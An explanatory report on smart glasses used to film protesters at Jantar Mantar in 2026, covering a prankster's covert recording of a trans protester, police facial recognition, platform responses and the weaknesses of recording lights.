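# Smart glasses used to film protesters in India

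## What are smart glasses, and what were the two protests about?

Smart glasses are spectacles with a built-in camera, microphone and computer link. In 2026 people wore them at two protests at Jantar Mantar, the designated protest ground in central Delhi. On 29 March an Instagram prankster used a pair to secretly film Shubnam, a transfeminine protester. On 20 July a senior police officer wore smart glasses at a student protest. The Indian news site Newslaundry covered both incidents in one report on 23 July, *First a prankster, now a policeman* (Rebelo, 2026).

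### Two kinds of smart glasses

The prankster wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, consumer camera glasses that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. The wearer can take photos and video and ask an AI assistant questions aloud. In India, the older model starts at Rs 22,400 and the newer one costs close to Rs 40,000, according to Rebelo. Meta put a small LED, the recording light, on the frame to warn bystanders, meaning people filmed without their agreement. The wearer can keep a recording or upload it, and an uploaded clip can reach millions of people, who can then copy it.

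Facial-recognition glasses, made by the Indian firm AjnaLens, are police equipment. Like consumer glasses, they capture images, but their software also compares each face in view with a database and alerts the officer if one resembles a face on file. Consumer glasses can expose a bystander to strangers online, while facial-recognition glasses can lead an officer to identify the person on the spot, rightly or wrongly.

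Press accounts often do not distinguish between the different kinds of surveillance equipment police use at protests. Consumer smart glasses only record, so an officer wearing smart glasses is not necessarily matching faces. Police can also match faces without glasses. In July, Delhi Police had four facial-recognition units at the entry and exit points of the student protest, according to *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026). *When State Watches Protest* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a police command vehicle with cameras on a telescopic mast.

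### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition is software that turns a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers of stored faces. It works in four steps:

1. The software searches each video frame for a face, cuts it out, and usually turns and resizes it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
2. A neural network converts the cut-out into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the network on a great many photographs, so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.
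3. The software computes a similarity score between the new list and every list in the database. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they spread apart.
4. If a score passes a set value, the similarity threshold, the software reports a match.

A match therefore means that two faces look similar. Poor light, a turned head or an old photograph can push the right person's score below the threshold, and a lookalike can score above it. The lookalike then causes a false match, in which the system reports that a face belongs to someone in the database when it does not. Whoever runs the system can lower the threshold to find more wanted people, but this also produces more false matches. Raising it has the opposite effect. A larger database also produces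 more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and compares each passer-by with 100,000 stored faces, about one passer-by in ten will set off a false match.

Police officials described much the same sequence to Mehrotra. High-resolution cameras capture faces from a distance, the system compares them with police records, and an alert goes to the unit concerned. They said that the system looks only for wanted people, absconders and "history-sheeters" (people with a criminal history on police files), and that it does not draw on Aadhaar, the national identity database. This limits whom the system can identify, but it still scans every passing face, because the software has to convert a face into numbers before it can check whether that face is on file.

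### Jantar Mantar

Jantar Mantar is an 18th-century observatory a couple of kilometres from Parliament, and the protest ground beside it has the same name. Delhi's large demonstrations used to take place at the Boat Club, on the ceremonial avenue then called Rajpath. The Jantar Mantar ground became the official site in 1993, according to HuffPost's *From the Boat Club to Ramlila Maidan via Jantar Mantar*. In 2017 the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, ordered protests to move to the Ramlila grounds because of noise and disturbance to residents.

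The Supreme Court took a different view in July 2018, when it ruled out a blanket ban on protests at Jantar Mantar and the Boat Club but let the government issue guidelines, as Scroll reported in *Government cannot impose blanket ban on demonstrations in Central Delhi* (2018). A workers' and farmers' organisation had brought the case, *Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan v. Union of India* (2018), to challenge the police practice of issuing one prohibitory order after another for central Delhi.

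Police have since closed Jantar Mantar to protests again, at least on paper. An order of 11 October 2026 removed it from the list of designated venues and named Ramlila Ground, CBD Ground and Burari Ground instead, according to Outlook India's *'No Longer A Protest Site'* (2026). In March and July, protesters were still supposed to go to Jantar Mantar. Having a single official ground close to Parliament makes a cause more visible, but it also makes its supporters easy to find for anyone who wants to film them.

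### The trans rights protest of 29 March

The March protesters opposed the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Bill, 2026. They gathered and were filmed on 29 March, after both houses of Parliament had passed the bill but before it became an Act, though press accounts are unclear about whether the protest came before or after the votes. The government introduced the bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 13 March. The Lok Sabha passed it by voice vote on 24 March, and the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, passed it on 25 March (Amnesty International USA, 2026). The President gave assent on 30 March, but this did not bring the Act into force, because its opening section says it takes effect on a date that the central government has to notify.

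The bill amended a 2019 Act that defined a transgender person as anyone whose gender did not match the one assigned at birth. This definition included trans men and trans women, with or without surgery or hormones, and genderqueer people. The Act also gave transgender people a right to a self-perceived gender identity. *Issues for Consideration* (Sriram, 2026), a briefing for the Delhi institute PRS Legislative Research, compares the old rules with the new.

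The amendment deletes the right to self-perceived identity and replaces the general definition with a list. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) lists people with socio-cultural identities such as hijra and kinner, people with specified intersex variations, and people whom others have compelled to assume a transgender identity. It retrospectively excludes people with "self-perceived sexual identities", using the words "nor shall ever have been so included". International IDEA notes in *Parliament adopts amendment to Transgender Persons Rights Bill* (2026) that trans men, trans women and non-binary people whose identity rests on self-identification alone therefore lose legal recognition.

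The amendment also requires the District Magistrate, the chief administrator of a district, to examine a medical board's recommendation before deciding on a transgender person's application for a certificate of identity. Hospitals must report the details of anyone who has had surgery to change gender.

The government argued that the old definition was too vague to identify who should receive benefits under the Act. Sriram doubts that the new one fixes this, since hijra and kinner are social identities and it is unclear how a board of doctors would recognise them. Applicants rejected by a magistrate still cannot appeal, according to the briefing; by 11 March officials had rejected 5,566 applications. According to Outlook India's *Activists, Students Protest Passage Of Transgender Persons (Protection Of Rights) Amendment Bill* (2026), protesters at Jantar Mantar wanted the bill sent to a parliamentary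 standing committee and feared for the networks through which trans people support one another. They were worried about new offences with long prison terms, including one for using "allurement" or "undue influence" to make a person present as transgender and then putting that person to begging or forced labour.

### The CJP protest

The July protest was part of a dispute over examinations. On 3 May more than 2 million people sat NEET, the national entrance exam for medical degrees, competing for fewer than 130,000 places. An exam coach noticed that a "guess paper" circulating online closely matched the real one, and police concluded that the questions had leaked. Some buyers had paid as much as 5,000 rupees for the guess paper on WhatsApp, according to *‘Cockroach Movement’ Forces Out India’s Education Minister* (Wang, 2026). The authorities cancelled the exam on 12 May.

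A few days later Chief Justice Surya Kant, at an unrelated hearing, likened some unemployed young people to "cockroaches" and "parasites". He later said he meant people who enter the professions with fake degrees. On 16 May Abhijeet Dipke, a political communications strategist, launched a mock party online called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a play on the name of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. It gained millions of followers, held its first protests in Delhi in early June, and on 20 June began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar to demand the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan. The activist Sonam Wangchuk started a hunger strike there on 28 June. Support for the sit-in swelled after police took him to hospital by force on 18 July.

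On 20 July, tens of thousands of people defied police orders and set out for Parliament. Riot police used tear gas and batons against them. *How India's youth-led 'Cockroach' movement challenges Modi* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that mobile internet went down in parts of the city. *India's youth-led Cockroach movement vows to continue protest after police crackdown* (Saaliq and Ganguly, 2026) reports that 118 security personnel and 60 protesters were injured, citing only Delhi Police.

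Police and the CJP disagree about who started the violence. Police said that protesters breached barricades and attacked officers, while the CJP said that the police struck without provocation. Human Rights Watch, in *India* (2026), based its account on nine interviews and ten videos that it verified. Six of the videos show officers using batons or tear gas on protesters or throwing stones at them, and one shows protesters beating an officer. The organisation called the protests largely peaceful and the police's use of force excessive. Witnesses told it that many officers wore no name tags. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2026), written by a law student in Mumbai, records the same complaint and adds that Delhi Police later ordered all personnel on duty to wear proper uniform.

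Pradhan, the minister, resigned on 25 July. He accepted no fault and spoke of denying "anti-national forces" a chance to exploit the unrest. The sit-in had lasted 36 days, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Gen Z at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

The two causes overlapped at CJP events. The artist Harshit Singh spoke about the transgender amendment from the CJP stage on 20 June. In queerbeat's *How queer activists platformed trans rights at the CJP protest* (2026), Singh describes thousands of people joining a chant for its withdrawal. Singh also recalls that right-wing reporters interviewed queer protesters at a CJP event on 6 June and posted transphobic versions of the interviews online. This was two weeks before the sit-in began and six weeks before the officer appeared in smart glasses.

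### Puttaswamy and NALSA

The legal arguments about both episodes draw on two Supreme Court judgments. In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, protected under Article 21 of the Constitution as part of life and personal liberty. Apar Gupta, founder director of the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a Delhi digital rights organisation, cites the judgment's view that privacy attaches to the person, not the place. Gupta told Rebelo that people in a public square accept a stranger's glance, but not being covertly filmed and broadcast to millions.

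The right has limits. Under Puttaswamy the state may restrict privacy if it meets three conditions:

- a law authorises the restriction
- the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as the prevention of crime
- the means are proportionate to that aim

India has no dedicated law on facial recognition (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*), so the dispute over the July cameras starts with whether any law authorised them. Petitioners have taken it to the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court. The MP A. A. Rahim filed a case in the Supreme Court (Bakshi, 2026, *MP Moves Supreme Court Against Police Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*), and the police have responded there (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*). The three conditions bind the state, so they apply more readily to a police camera than to a prankster's.

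In *National Legal Services Authority v. Union of India* (2014), or NALSA, the court affirmed transgender people's right to identify their own gender as part of the personal autonomy and liberty protected by Article 21. It also directed governments to provide legal recognition, welfare measures and protection from discrimination. Because the court found this right in the Constitution, Parliament cannot remove it with an ordinary Act, even though it can repeal the right it wrote into the 2019 Act. By 11 April, rights groups were challenging the amendment in court (Yadav and Kumar, 2026, *India curbs transgender rights with new law*).

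### Timeline of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Delhi Police present facial-recognition glasses for use at the Republic Day parade |
| 13 March | The government introduces the transgender amendment bill in the Lok Sabha |
| 24 March | The Lok Sabha passes the bill |
| 25 March | The Rajya Sabha passes the bill |
| 29 March | Trans rights protest at Jantar Mantar; the prankster films Shubnam |
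| 30 March | The President assents to the bill |
| 3 May | More than 2 million candidates sit the NEET exam |
| 12 May | The authorities cancel the exam |
| 16 May | Abhijeet Dipke launches the CJP online |
| 26 May | Shubnam learns that the clip is on Instagram |
| 20 June | The CJP begins its sit-in at Jantar Mantar |
| Late June | Instagram removes the clip |
| 28 June | Sonam Wangchuk begins a hunger strike |
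| 18 July | Police take Wangchuk to hospital by force |
| 20 July | March to Parliament and clashes; a senior officer wears smart glasses at the site |
| 23 July | Newslaundry publishes its report on both episodes |
| 24 July | Police sources describe four facial-recognition units at the sit-in |
| 25 July | Dharmendra Pradhan resigns and the sit-in ends |
| 28 July | Live Law reports A. A. Rahim's petition to the Supreme Court |
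| August | Police tell the Supreme Court that their system identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between 20 and 26 July |
| 10 October | Police refuse permission for a new CJP protest at Jantar Mantar and detain its leaders |
| 11 October | Police remove Jantar Mantar from the list of protest venues |
| Mid-October | The CJP suspends its protests until after the Diwali festival in November |

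## How was a trans protester filmed in secret, and what followed?

On 29 March, Shubnam, a graphic designer and artist, joined the trans rights protest at Jantar Mantar. An Instagram creator known as Parley, who specialises in pranks meant to provoke anger, used Ray-Ban Meta glasses to secretly record Shubnam swearing at him. About two months later, he posted an edited clip, which drew millions of views.

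The main sources are two articles by Rebelo, a Newslaundry report and *An Indian Trans Person’s Harrowing Encounter Fuels Backlash Against Meta AI* (2026), which Tech Policy Press published a day later. Both rely heavily on interviews with Shubnam. Parley did not respond to Rebelo's interview request.

### The filming

Hundreds of trans people and activists gathered at Jantar Mantar on 26 March, the day after the Rajya Sabha passed the transgender amendment bill, according to ThePrint's *‘Give us poison’* (2026). Parley filmed Shubnam at another protest there three days later.

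The organisers of that protest had posted volunteers to discourage filming, because many participants were not publicly out as trans or queer. Influencers regularly post mocking clips after pride marches and protests, and organisers often warn participants about them, according to *Queer protesters refuse to be a meme*, a June 2026 opinion piece in ThePrint. Volunteers can approach someone who is holding up a phone, but camera glasses are much harder to notice, and their small recording light did not alert Shubnam.

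In a video posted on Instagram after the clip went viral, Shubnam said that three of Parley's friends were recording with a phone, and that seeing this provoked the outburst that the glasses recorded. Apar Gupta of the IFF told Rebelo that Parley had baited Shubnam with hostile questions. Both accounts could be true, but Parley's clip doesn't reliably show which came first, because he edited it before posting it.

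The recording of Shubnam also briefly shows Nipunika Sachdeva, a community manager at the media platform Youth Ki Awaaz who had come in solidarity.

### When the clip appeared

Shubnam learned about the video from a text message on 26 May, 58 days after the protest. In the Newslaundry report, Rebelo puts the gap between filming and upload at nearly two months. The Tech Policy Press version dates the upload to "late May, three weeks after the protest", which cannot be right because the same article dates the protest to 29 March.

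Rebelo writes in both reports that Instagram removed the clip three weeks later, and in the Newslaundry report that this was in late June. But three weeks from 26 May is 16 June. Rebelo may have counted from a later event, such as the first complaints to Instagram, but does not say so. The safest reading is that Instagram left the clip up for at least three weeks and removed it in the second half of June.

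Shubnam's own video has a similar problem. Rebelo dates it to "two weeks after the incident", which must mean two weeks after the upload, because the clip was not yet online two weeks after the protest. That would put the video in the second week of June. An opinion piece in ThePrint on 14 June mentions a recent video by Shubnam, whose name it spells "Shabnam".

### How it spread

Rebelo describes Parley as relatively unknown, so his own followers can hardly account for an audience of millions. Much of that audience came through Instagram's recommendation system. Its Reels feed shows people short videos from accounts they do not follow, ranked largely by how likely they are to hold attention. A clip that makes people stop, comment or send it to a friend can do well whether they enjoyed it or hated it. Sachdeva reported the clip to Instagram and then found that the app kept recommending other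 videos from Parley's account.

Some users then used AI to make images from the clip that likened Shubnam to a witch in a Hindi cartoon, and Shubnam said that people also used AI to edit pictures of them. Several right-wing Hindu nationalist accounts on X downloaded the clip and posted it there, in what Rebelo thought looked like a call for mass bullying. In an hour-long YouTube livestream, Parley complained that other accounts were getting more traction from the video than he was.

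Sharma (2026), in *Smart Glasses, Gender-Based Violence, and the Governance Gap*, a law student's commentary, says the footage had passed three million views by May. Rebelo gives more than five million on Instagram before the removal and 9.8 million on YouTube. These figures can all be correct, since Sharma's is earlier and does not name a platform. They count plays, which may include several by the same person, and leave out memes and copies on X.

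Most public criticism has focused on Meta, the company behind both the glasses and Instagram. By these figures, though, the clip had almost twice as many views on YouTube, which Alphabet owns, as on Instagram.

### What the platforms did

| Platform | Reported views | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 5 million | Told users that the clip broke no rule, then removed it in June |
| YouTube | 9.8 million | Removed the clip in July after a copyright claim by Shubnam |
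| X | Not reported | Copies still online in late July |
| Reddit | Not reported | Did not remove the post, according to Sachdeva |

People who reported the video to Instagram received an automated reply saying it did not violate the platform's Community Standards. Rebelo notes that this appears to contradict Instagram's own guidelines on bullying and harassment. Instagram eventually deleted the clip after continued pressure from LGBTQIA+ groups and individuals. Neither of Rebelo's reports gives a reason for the reversal. Meta's statement to Rebelo covered the recording light and users' responsibilities, but not the decision about the video.

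Sachdeva had expected the first refusal, and said that people in the community now understand "that Instagram just doesn't take action". For *Instagram is like a karela* (a bitter gourd), Kanchan interviewed 23 queer and trans women and non-binary people in India who use Instagram, some of them community organisers. Kanchan treats the app as a public sphere for queer politics, but one governed by a company and the state and restricted by profit, censorship and algorithms.

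In a similar case in Bengaluru in 2025, police arrested a man who had secretly filmed women with his phone rather than smart glasses and had posted more than fifty of the videos on Instagram. Sharma recounts that one of the women, a student, unsuccessfully asked Instagram to remove her video and meanwhile received vulgar messages from strangers.

YouTube acted later than Instagram and on different grounds, removing the video because Shubnam claimed to own the copyright. There is no sign that YouTube judged the video to be harassment. Copyright in a recording normally belongs to whoever made it, not to the person who appears in it, and Rebelo does not explain the basis for Shubnam's claim. YouTube did not answer Rebelo's questions. Parley's livestream about the clip remained on the site.

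New copies kept appearing after both removals. Shubnam spent several weeks consulting a lawyer and working with the Rati Foundation, an Indian civil society organisation that deals with online image abuse, to get them taken down. Someone has to find each copy and report it to the site hosting it, because removing one upload doesn't remove the copies on other sites.

### What happened to Shubnam

Shubnam told Rebelo that they had lived fairly quietly for ten years. After the clip spread, strangers began to recognise them. "I'm being clocked everywhere now," they said. People in the street stared at them with either a smirk or "angry intolerance".

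Some of those strangers asked whether Shubnam was "the same CJP person", although Shubnam had never attended a CJP event. The confusion probably arose because videos mocking queer people at the first CJP protest in Delhi circulated in June, at the same time as Parley's clip. In Shubnam's own neighbourhood, a man remarked after they had passed him that people like them wanted a lot of freedom. Shubnam, who was wearing a T-shirt and shorts at the time, said they had not yet gone out in a saree again.

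Shubnam was already moving house when the clip appeared. They described house-hunting as hard for trans people, and it had left them drained. The sudden attention came when they most needed rest. Shubnam does not say that any landlord turned them away because of the clip.

Shubnam was also wary of filing a cyberbullying complaint because it would have meant visiting a police station. They said that, as a transfeminine person, they had had bad experiences with some officers and avoided the police where possible. This left them to deal mainly with the platforms, which had initially turned them down.

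Shubnam said in a video reply that they had been forced onto social media, where they had never appeared before, to push back against the hatred. Far fewer people saw the reply than the original clip. In it, Shubnam explained that Parley had filmed without consent and argued that the episode showed why trans people needed legal protection, which was the subject of the protest.

In a separate interview, for Feminism in India's *Is India Ready To Handle AI Glasses?* (2026), Shubnam said that being in public does not give strangers or companies permission to use someone's personhood for their own ends. They said that with such a recording, "a person's social standing is basically in someone else's control". Sharma argues that who sees the footage matters more than how many people see it, because relatives and neighbours have power over a person's life that distant strangers lack. The footage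 also risked outing trans and queer people at the March protest.

All of this comes from Shubnam's account, and nobody has tried to measure the harm independently. But the account is consistent across interviews, and the images and reposts Rebelo describes make it easy to believe.

### Similar clips of queer protesters

Content creators filmed queer people to ridicule them before anyone brought smart glasses to Jantar Mantar, and most did so openly. The artist Harshit Singh told ThePrint that YouTube took down a video in February, after the Delhi Pride march, once people had tagged the company 2,000 times.

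The best documented cases are the videos that right-wing reporters made at the CJP protest of 6 June. Ujjwal Singh, aged 19, had just finished school and came to protest about exam leaks. A reporter from the outlet 99 Khabar asked Singh a question that contained a slur, and posted the exchange on Instagram. The video had 7.8 million views by mid-June, compared with the few thousand that the reporter's videos usually get.

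A reporter from The Pamphlet took a friendlier approach, hugging Harshit Singh and wishing the group a happy Pride Month. Harshit talked to her at length about student suicides and the failures of the education system. None of that appeared in the published video, but she kept a moment in which Harshit did not know about a jailed activist. Her video of Ujjwal, with mocking sound effects, reached 4.6 million views.

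In a video responding to the clips, Ujjwal said they had left Ghaziabad, a city next to Delhi, at 7:30 in the morning to talk about education, but reporters had asked about their clothes, gender and sexuality. *'Questions Were About My Gender...'* (Deekonda, 2026) quotes Ujjwal as saying that people take no time to make things viral "or to defame queer folks". According to ThePrint, Ujjwal's household threw them out after the videos went viral.

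Unlike Shubnam, who was secretly filmed with the glasses, these protesters knew they were on camera and could choose what to say, though not how it was edited. The results were similar, with millions of views, a wave of abuse, and trouble at home or in the street. The glasses made it possible to film someone at a protest where volunteers were watching for cameras, but the audience for such clips and the reward for making them already existed.

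Even friendly attention could lead to harassment. At the July sit-in, other protesters urged trans women to insult politicians on camera because such videos were popular, according to ThePrint's *CJP protest had a queer problem. They were content, not equals* (2026), another opinion piece. One queer person was celebrated in several of these videos for a remark about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Days later they apologised to Modi and asked everyone to take the videos down because they were being harassed. On another night, three hijra people turned down a polite request for a video, saying their makeup was not at its best, and then left the crowd.

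On 26 July Vaivab Das, co-founder of the queer advocacy platform Yes, We Exist, wrote that mobs were singling out queer students near the protest site. Das asked trans and queer people to get in touch if they had found videos of themselves online that were taken without their consent. Harshit Singh told queerbeat that queer protesters felt comfortable inside the site, but had been heckled outside it and avoided travelling alone.

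### After July

Instagram publicly took a firmer position in July, weeks after removing Parley's clip. Most of the pressure came from abroad, over videos in which men wearing Meta glasses try pickup lines on women and film their reactions. Cole (2026) reports in *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* that four researchers at the University of Sydney watched hundreds of these videos to study how the creators work and what harm they do.

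Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the company would take down content that harasses or takes advantage of people, and Meta removed some creators' accounts, according to *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (Sataua, 2026). The policy also covers pranks on unsuspecting people, according to Australian Photography's *Instagram cracks down on harassment videos filmed with Meta smart glasses*. Parley's clip would fit that description. Mosseri was enforcing Instagram's existing rules on bullying and harassment, so the company could have applied them when users first reported the clip in May or June.

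Enforcement since then has been uneven. A month after the announcement Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider sent Meta a list of more than 20 harassing videos, and Meta took down nine. The Next Web's *Instagram blocked the search terms. Its algorithm serves the videos anyway* gives the details:

- Meta deleted one video by a creator who had used the same line on several women, and left up the others.
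- An account with 174,000 followers went down the morning after it appeared on the list. Its owner appealed and had it back a day later.
- Instagram blocked searches for two slang terms that creators use for such videos. After Notopoulos had interacted with a few of the videos, her Reels feed showed her almost nothing else.

Meta said it had removed thousands of pieces of content and several large accounts. Notopoulos's list was too small and too deliberately chosen to show what share of such videos Instagram misses, but the recommendations she received resembled what Sachdeva had experienced with Parley's account.

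At least one later complaint in India got the same answer as the complaints about Shubnam's video. On 24 July, a creator wearing smart glasses approached a man sitting alone in a café, followed him and secretly filmed him. The creator posted the video two days later, and it got more than 419,000 views. When the man reported it, Instagram told him the video did not violate its standards. The creator's account went offline temporarily, but the video was still up in late August, according to ThePrint's *Delhi man sues Meta over smart glasses* (2026). The IFF is helping the man with a legal claim.

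The Rati Foundation told Rebelo about another Indian case with a different result. A creator had used smart glasses to record his conversation with college students in the street. The video was not obscene, but platforms removed it because some of the students were minors. Shubnam and the man in the café are adults, so they could not seek removal on that ground.

In September Meta did apply its bullying rule to a video that criticised the glasses. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the programme maker Roel Maalderink had gone to Meta's Amsterdam office wearing the glasses and asked employees what they thought of them. Instagram removed the resulting satirical video, citing elements of bullying and intimidation, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta removes critical, widely viewed video about Meta’s “Pervert Glasses”* (2026). The group, which is a party to the dispute, says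 it had blurred every employee's face.

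## Can people tell when the glasses are recording, and where does the footage go?

Bystanders often cannot tell when consumer camera glasses are recording. They can overlook or misunderstand the recording light, and on newer models it can stay off while the AI assistant uses the camera. Photos and videos that wearers take for themselves stay on the glasses, and later on their phones, unless they share them. Images for the assistant go to Meta's systems, and contractors in Kenya say they have watched intimate footage from the glasses.

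### How a recording starts

Wearers can take a photo or start a video by pressing a button on the frame or, according to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), by speaking. Neither method looks much like filming, so people in view have little chance to object or turn away.

The camera can also switch on when a wearer asks the assistant about something in view, such as whether a sign allows parking, because the glasses need an image to answer. Julia Lindblom, a reporter at the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, told Rebelo that a simple question can make the glasses capture and send audio, images or video without the wearer or bystanders knowing. Meta also offers a live AI mode, in which the assistant stays on for a longer conversation. In 2025 wearers could use it for an hour or two, and Meta (2025) said it was working towards an assistant that is always available.

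The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, on sale in India since December 2025, have a 12-megapixel camera. They record 3K video, which is sharper than full HD, for up to three minutes at a time, according to Gizmochina (2025). The product page for Meta's *Wayfarer (Gen 2)* lists a weight of 51 grams for the standard frame, up to eight hours of battery life, and storage for more than 100 half-minute videos. A wearer could therefore film dozens of short clips during an afternoon's protest, but could not record the whole event continuously.

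Meta (2025) announced a starting price of Rs 39,900 in India, and the most expensive combination of frame and lenses cost Rs 45,700. In October 2026, Meta's Indian shop was offering the basic pair for Rs 31,920. A third generation, with the same camera resolution in a slimmer frame, came out in September at $449 (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet*). Meta launched another camera model alongside it for $249.

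### What the recording light does

Meta promises "A light you can't miss" on its marketing page *Privacy, built in every pair*. In an FAQ posted in July, Meta (2026) says the white light blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. It has no off switch. The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer hears it, and Meta says making it audible at a distance would be impractical.

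These rules apply to pictures that the wearer saves or streams. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes a different rule for questions to the assistant. The first Ray-Ban Meta model, from 2023, lights up whenever the camera is in use. On later models, the light can stay off when the picture is only for the assistant.

| Use of the camera | Recording light | Where the images go |
|---|---|---|
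| Photo to keep | Blinks briefly | The glasses, then the wearer's phone |
| Video to keep | Blinks throughout | The glasses, then the wearer's phone |
| Livestream | On | The streaming service |
| Question to the assistant, 2023 model | On | Meta's systems |
| Question to the assistant, later models | Can stay off | Meta's systems |

Meta argues that people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. If the light blinked during every conversation with the assistant, they might ignore it when someone was filming them. This is plausible, but it means unlit glasses may still be taking pictures. Meta says it protects bystanders in these cases by steps such as "removing key identifiable information". A bystander has no way to check that, or to tell at a glance which model a stranger is wearing.

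Parley was making a video to keep, so on any unaltered pair the light would have blinked throughout his encounter with Shubnam.

### Do bystanders notice and understand it?

The light is 2 mm across, compared with 0.9 mm on Ray-Ban Stories, the model before Ray-Ban Meta. At about seven metres, a 2 mm disc is as small as the finest detail that normal eyesight can make out. People can see a bright enough point of light from much further away, but it has to stand out from its surroundings, which is harder in sunshine. The light also faces forwards. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has said that people who are not directly in front of the wearer cannot know whether the glasses are recording, according to Outlook Business. At a crowded protest, other people's heads also block the view.

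*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about wearable devices, found users saying that the glasses' recording light was hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders did not know what the light was for, because they expected a recording camera to have a blinking red one. One user enjoyed "how sneaky they are", saying that a fiancée who disliked being photographed with a phone did not notice the glasses.

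Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues (2024), in *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, asked 15 people to keep a diary about wearing camera glasses for two weeks and then interviewed them. Some already owned a pair and others had never used one. The participants considered the existing recording indicators ineffective and thought the glasses' design hid the camera from anyone who did not know about it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a 2026 review, appears to summarise the same study and lists glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity as the reasons wearers gave for the indicators' ineffectiveness.

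The largest of these studies comes from China. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people as bystanders and 232 current or potential users as wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought that a recording light was sufficient. They gave these reasons for its shortcomings:

| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
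| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Means nothing to people who do not know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| The wearer can block it | 41.3% | 30.6% |

People who knew the glasses better rated the light somewhat higher, but even current users put it only around the middle of the scale. Before answering, everyone had seen photographs showing where the light is and read an explanation of what it means, which a stranger in the street would not have done. More than 80% of the respondents had a university degree, and the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public in China, let alone in India.

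Many people would not look for a recording light because they would not realise that the glasses had a camera. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by the consumer site Security.org, only 20% were very confident they could recognise such glasses. Among owners, 4% said they always tell people nearby when they are recording.

In 2023, Brian X. Chen of the New York Times took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted Chen about it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. Some people may have noticed but said nothing because, as Chen pointed out, it is rude to comment on a stranger's glasses.

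None of these researchers tested how many people could tell when the glasses were recording, so the share of bystanders who miss the light is unknown. Meta says it did "significant testing" to make the light visible in daytime, but gives no results. Still, its slogan is hard to reconcile with the accounts of wearers, bystanders and a reporter, who all describe much the same problem.

### Tampering and lookalikes

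Some users have covered or disabled the light. Since the 2023 model, the glasses have blocked the camera when they detect that the light is covered. In July 2026 Meta said it was updating them to also block the camera when they detect physical damage to the light. The company also removes ads for tampering services, can ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers.

In late August, Schoon (2026) described a further fix in *Meta Ray-Ban update will block the most obvious loophole*. In September, Kashif (2026) reported changes that make the light harder to hide on older models, in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*. Three rounds of fixes in about three months suggest that the earlier protection had gaps.

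Meta cannot update other companies' products. Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *Influencers Are Promoting Cheap Dupes of Meta AI Glasses* that online creators have been promoting cheap imitations of Meta's glasses, often with the lack of a recording light as the main selling point. Only a rule covering all manufacturers would apply to these imitations. A bill in Pennsylvania would amend the state's wiretapping law to require a visible recording light, and 85% of the Americans in the Security.org survey supported making such lights compulsory.

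### Detection apps and the Disney song trick

The press guide *The best ways to tell if someone is using AI glasses* (Peachey, 2026) recommends that bystanders look for the blinking light or use an app that identifies the glasses. Looking for the light has all the weaknesses described above, and it doesn't work on imitations that have no light.

Detection apps generally scan for the Bluetooth signals that a device sends to connect with a phone. An alert can show that smart glasses are probably nearby, but not who is wearing them or whether the camera is on. The apps may also miss models they aren't programmed to recognise, and users must install them beforehand. Organisers who want to discourage filming could treat an alert as a reason to look around, but it would be poor grounds for accusing anyone, particularly as some blind people rely on the glasses.

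One odd suggestion is to play a Disney song, in the hope that a platform's copyright software will recognise it in the uploaded video and block or mute the video. Hindustan Times' *Disney songs, a 'covert' Khan Market video & a legal notice* (2026), a guide for Indian readers, includes this suggestion. Foley's *So, it seems Disney music is our only protection* (2026) treats it as a measure for desperate times.

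Playing copyrighted music does not stop the recording. The person who made it can remove the sound, add subtitles or cut the part with the music, and Parley did edit his clip before posting it. Platforms also have licences for a lot of popular music, so their software may let the video through, and at a noisy protest it might not detect the song. Platforms can act on copyright when they have not acted on harassment, and YouTube took down the clip of Shubnam only after a copyright claim. But a person made that claim about a particular video, and a song playing in the background gives a bystander no rights over the footage.

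### What stays on the phone and what goes to Meta

The glasses first store ordinary photos and videos internally. The wearer chooses when to import them to a phone's gallery. Meta says nobody else can see them unless the wearer shares them, either by posting them or by using them with Meta AI. This is limited comfort for bystanders, since the wearer alone makes that decision.

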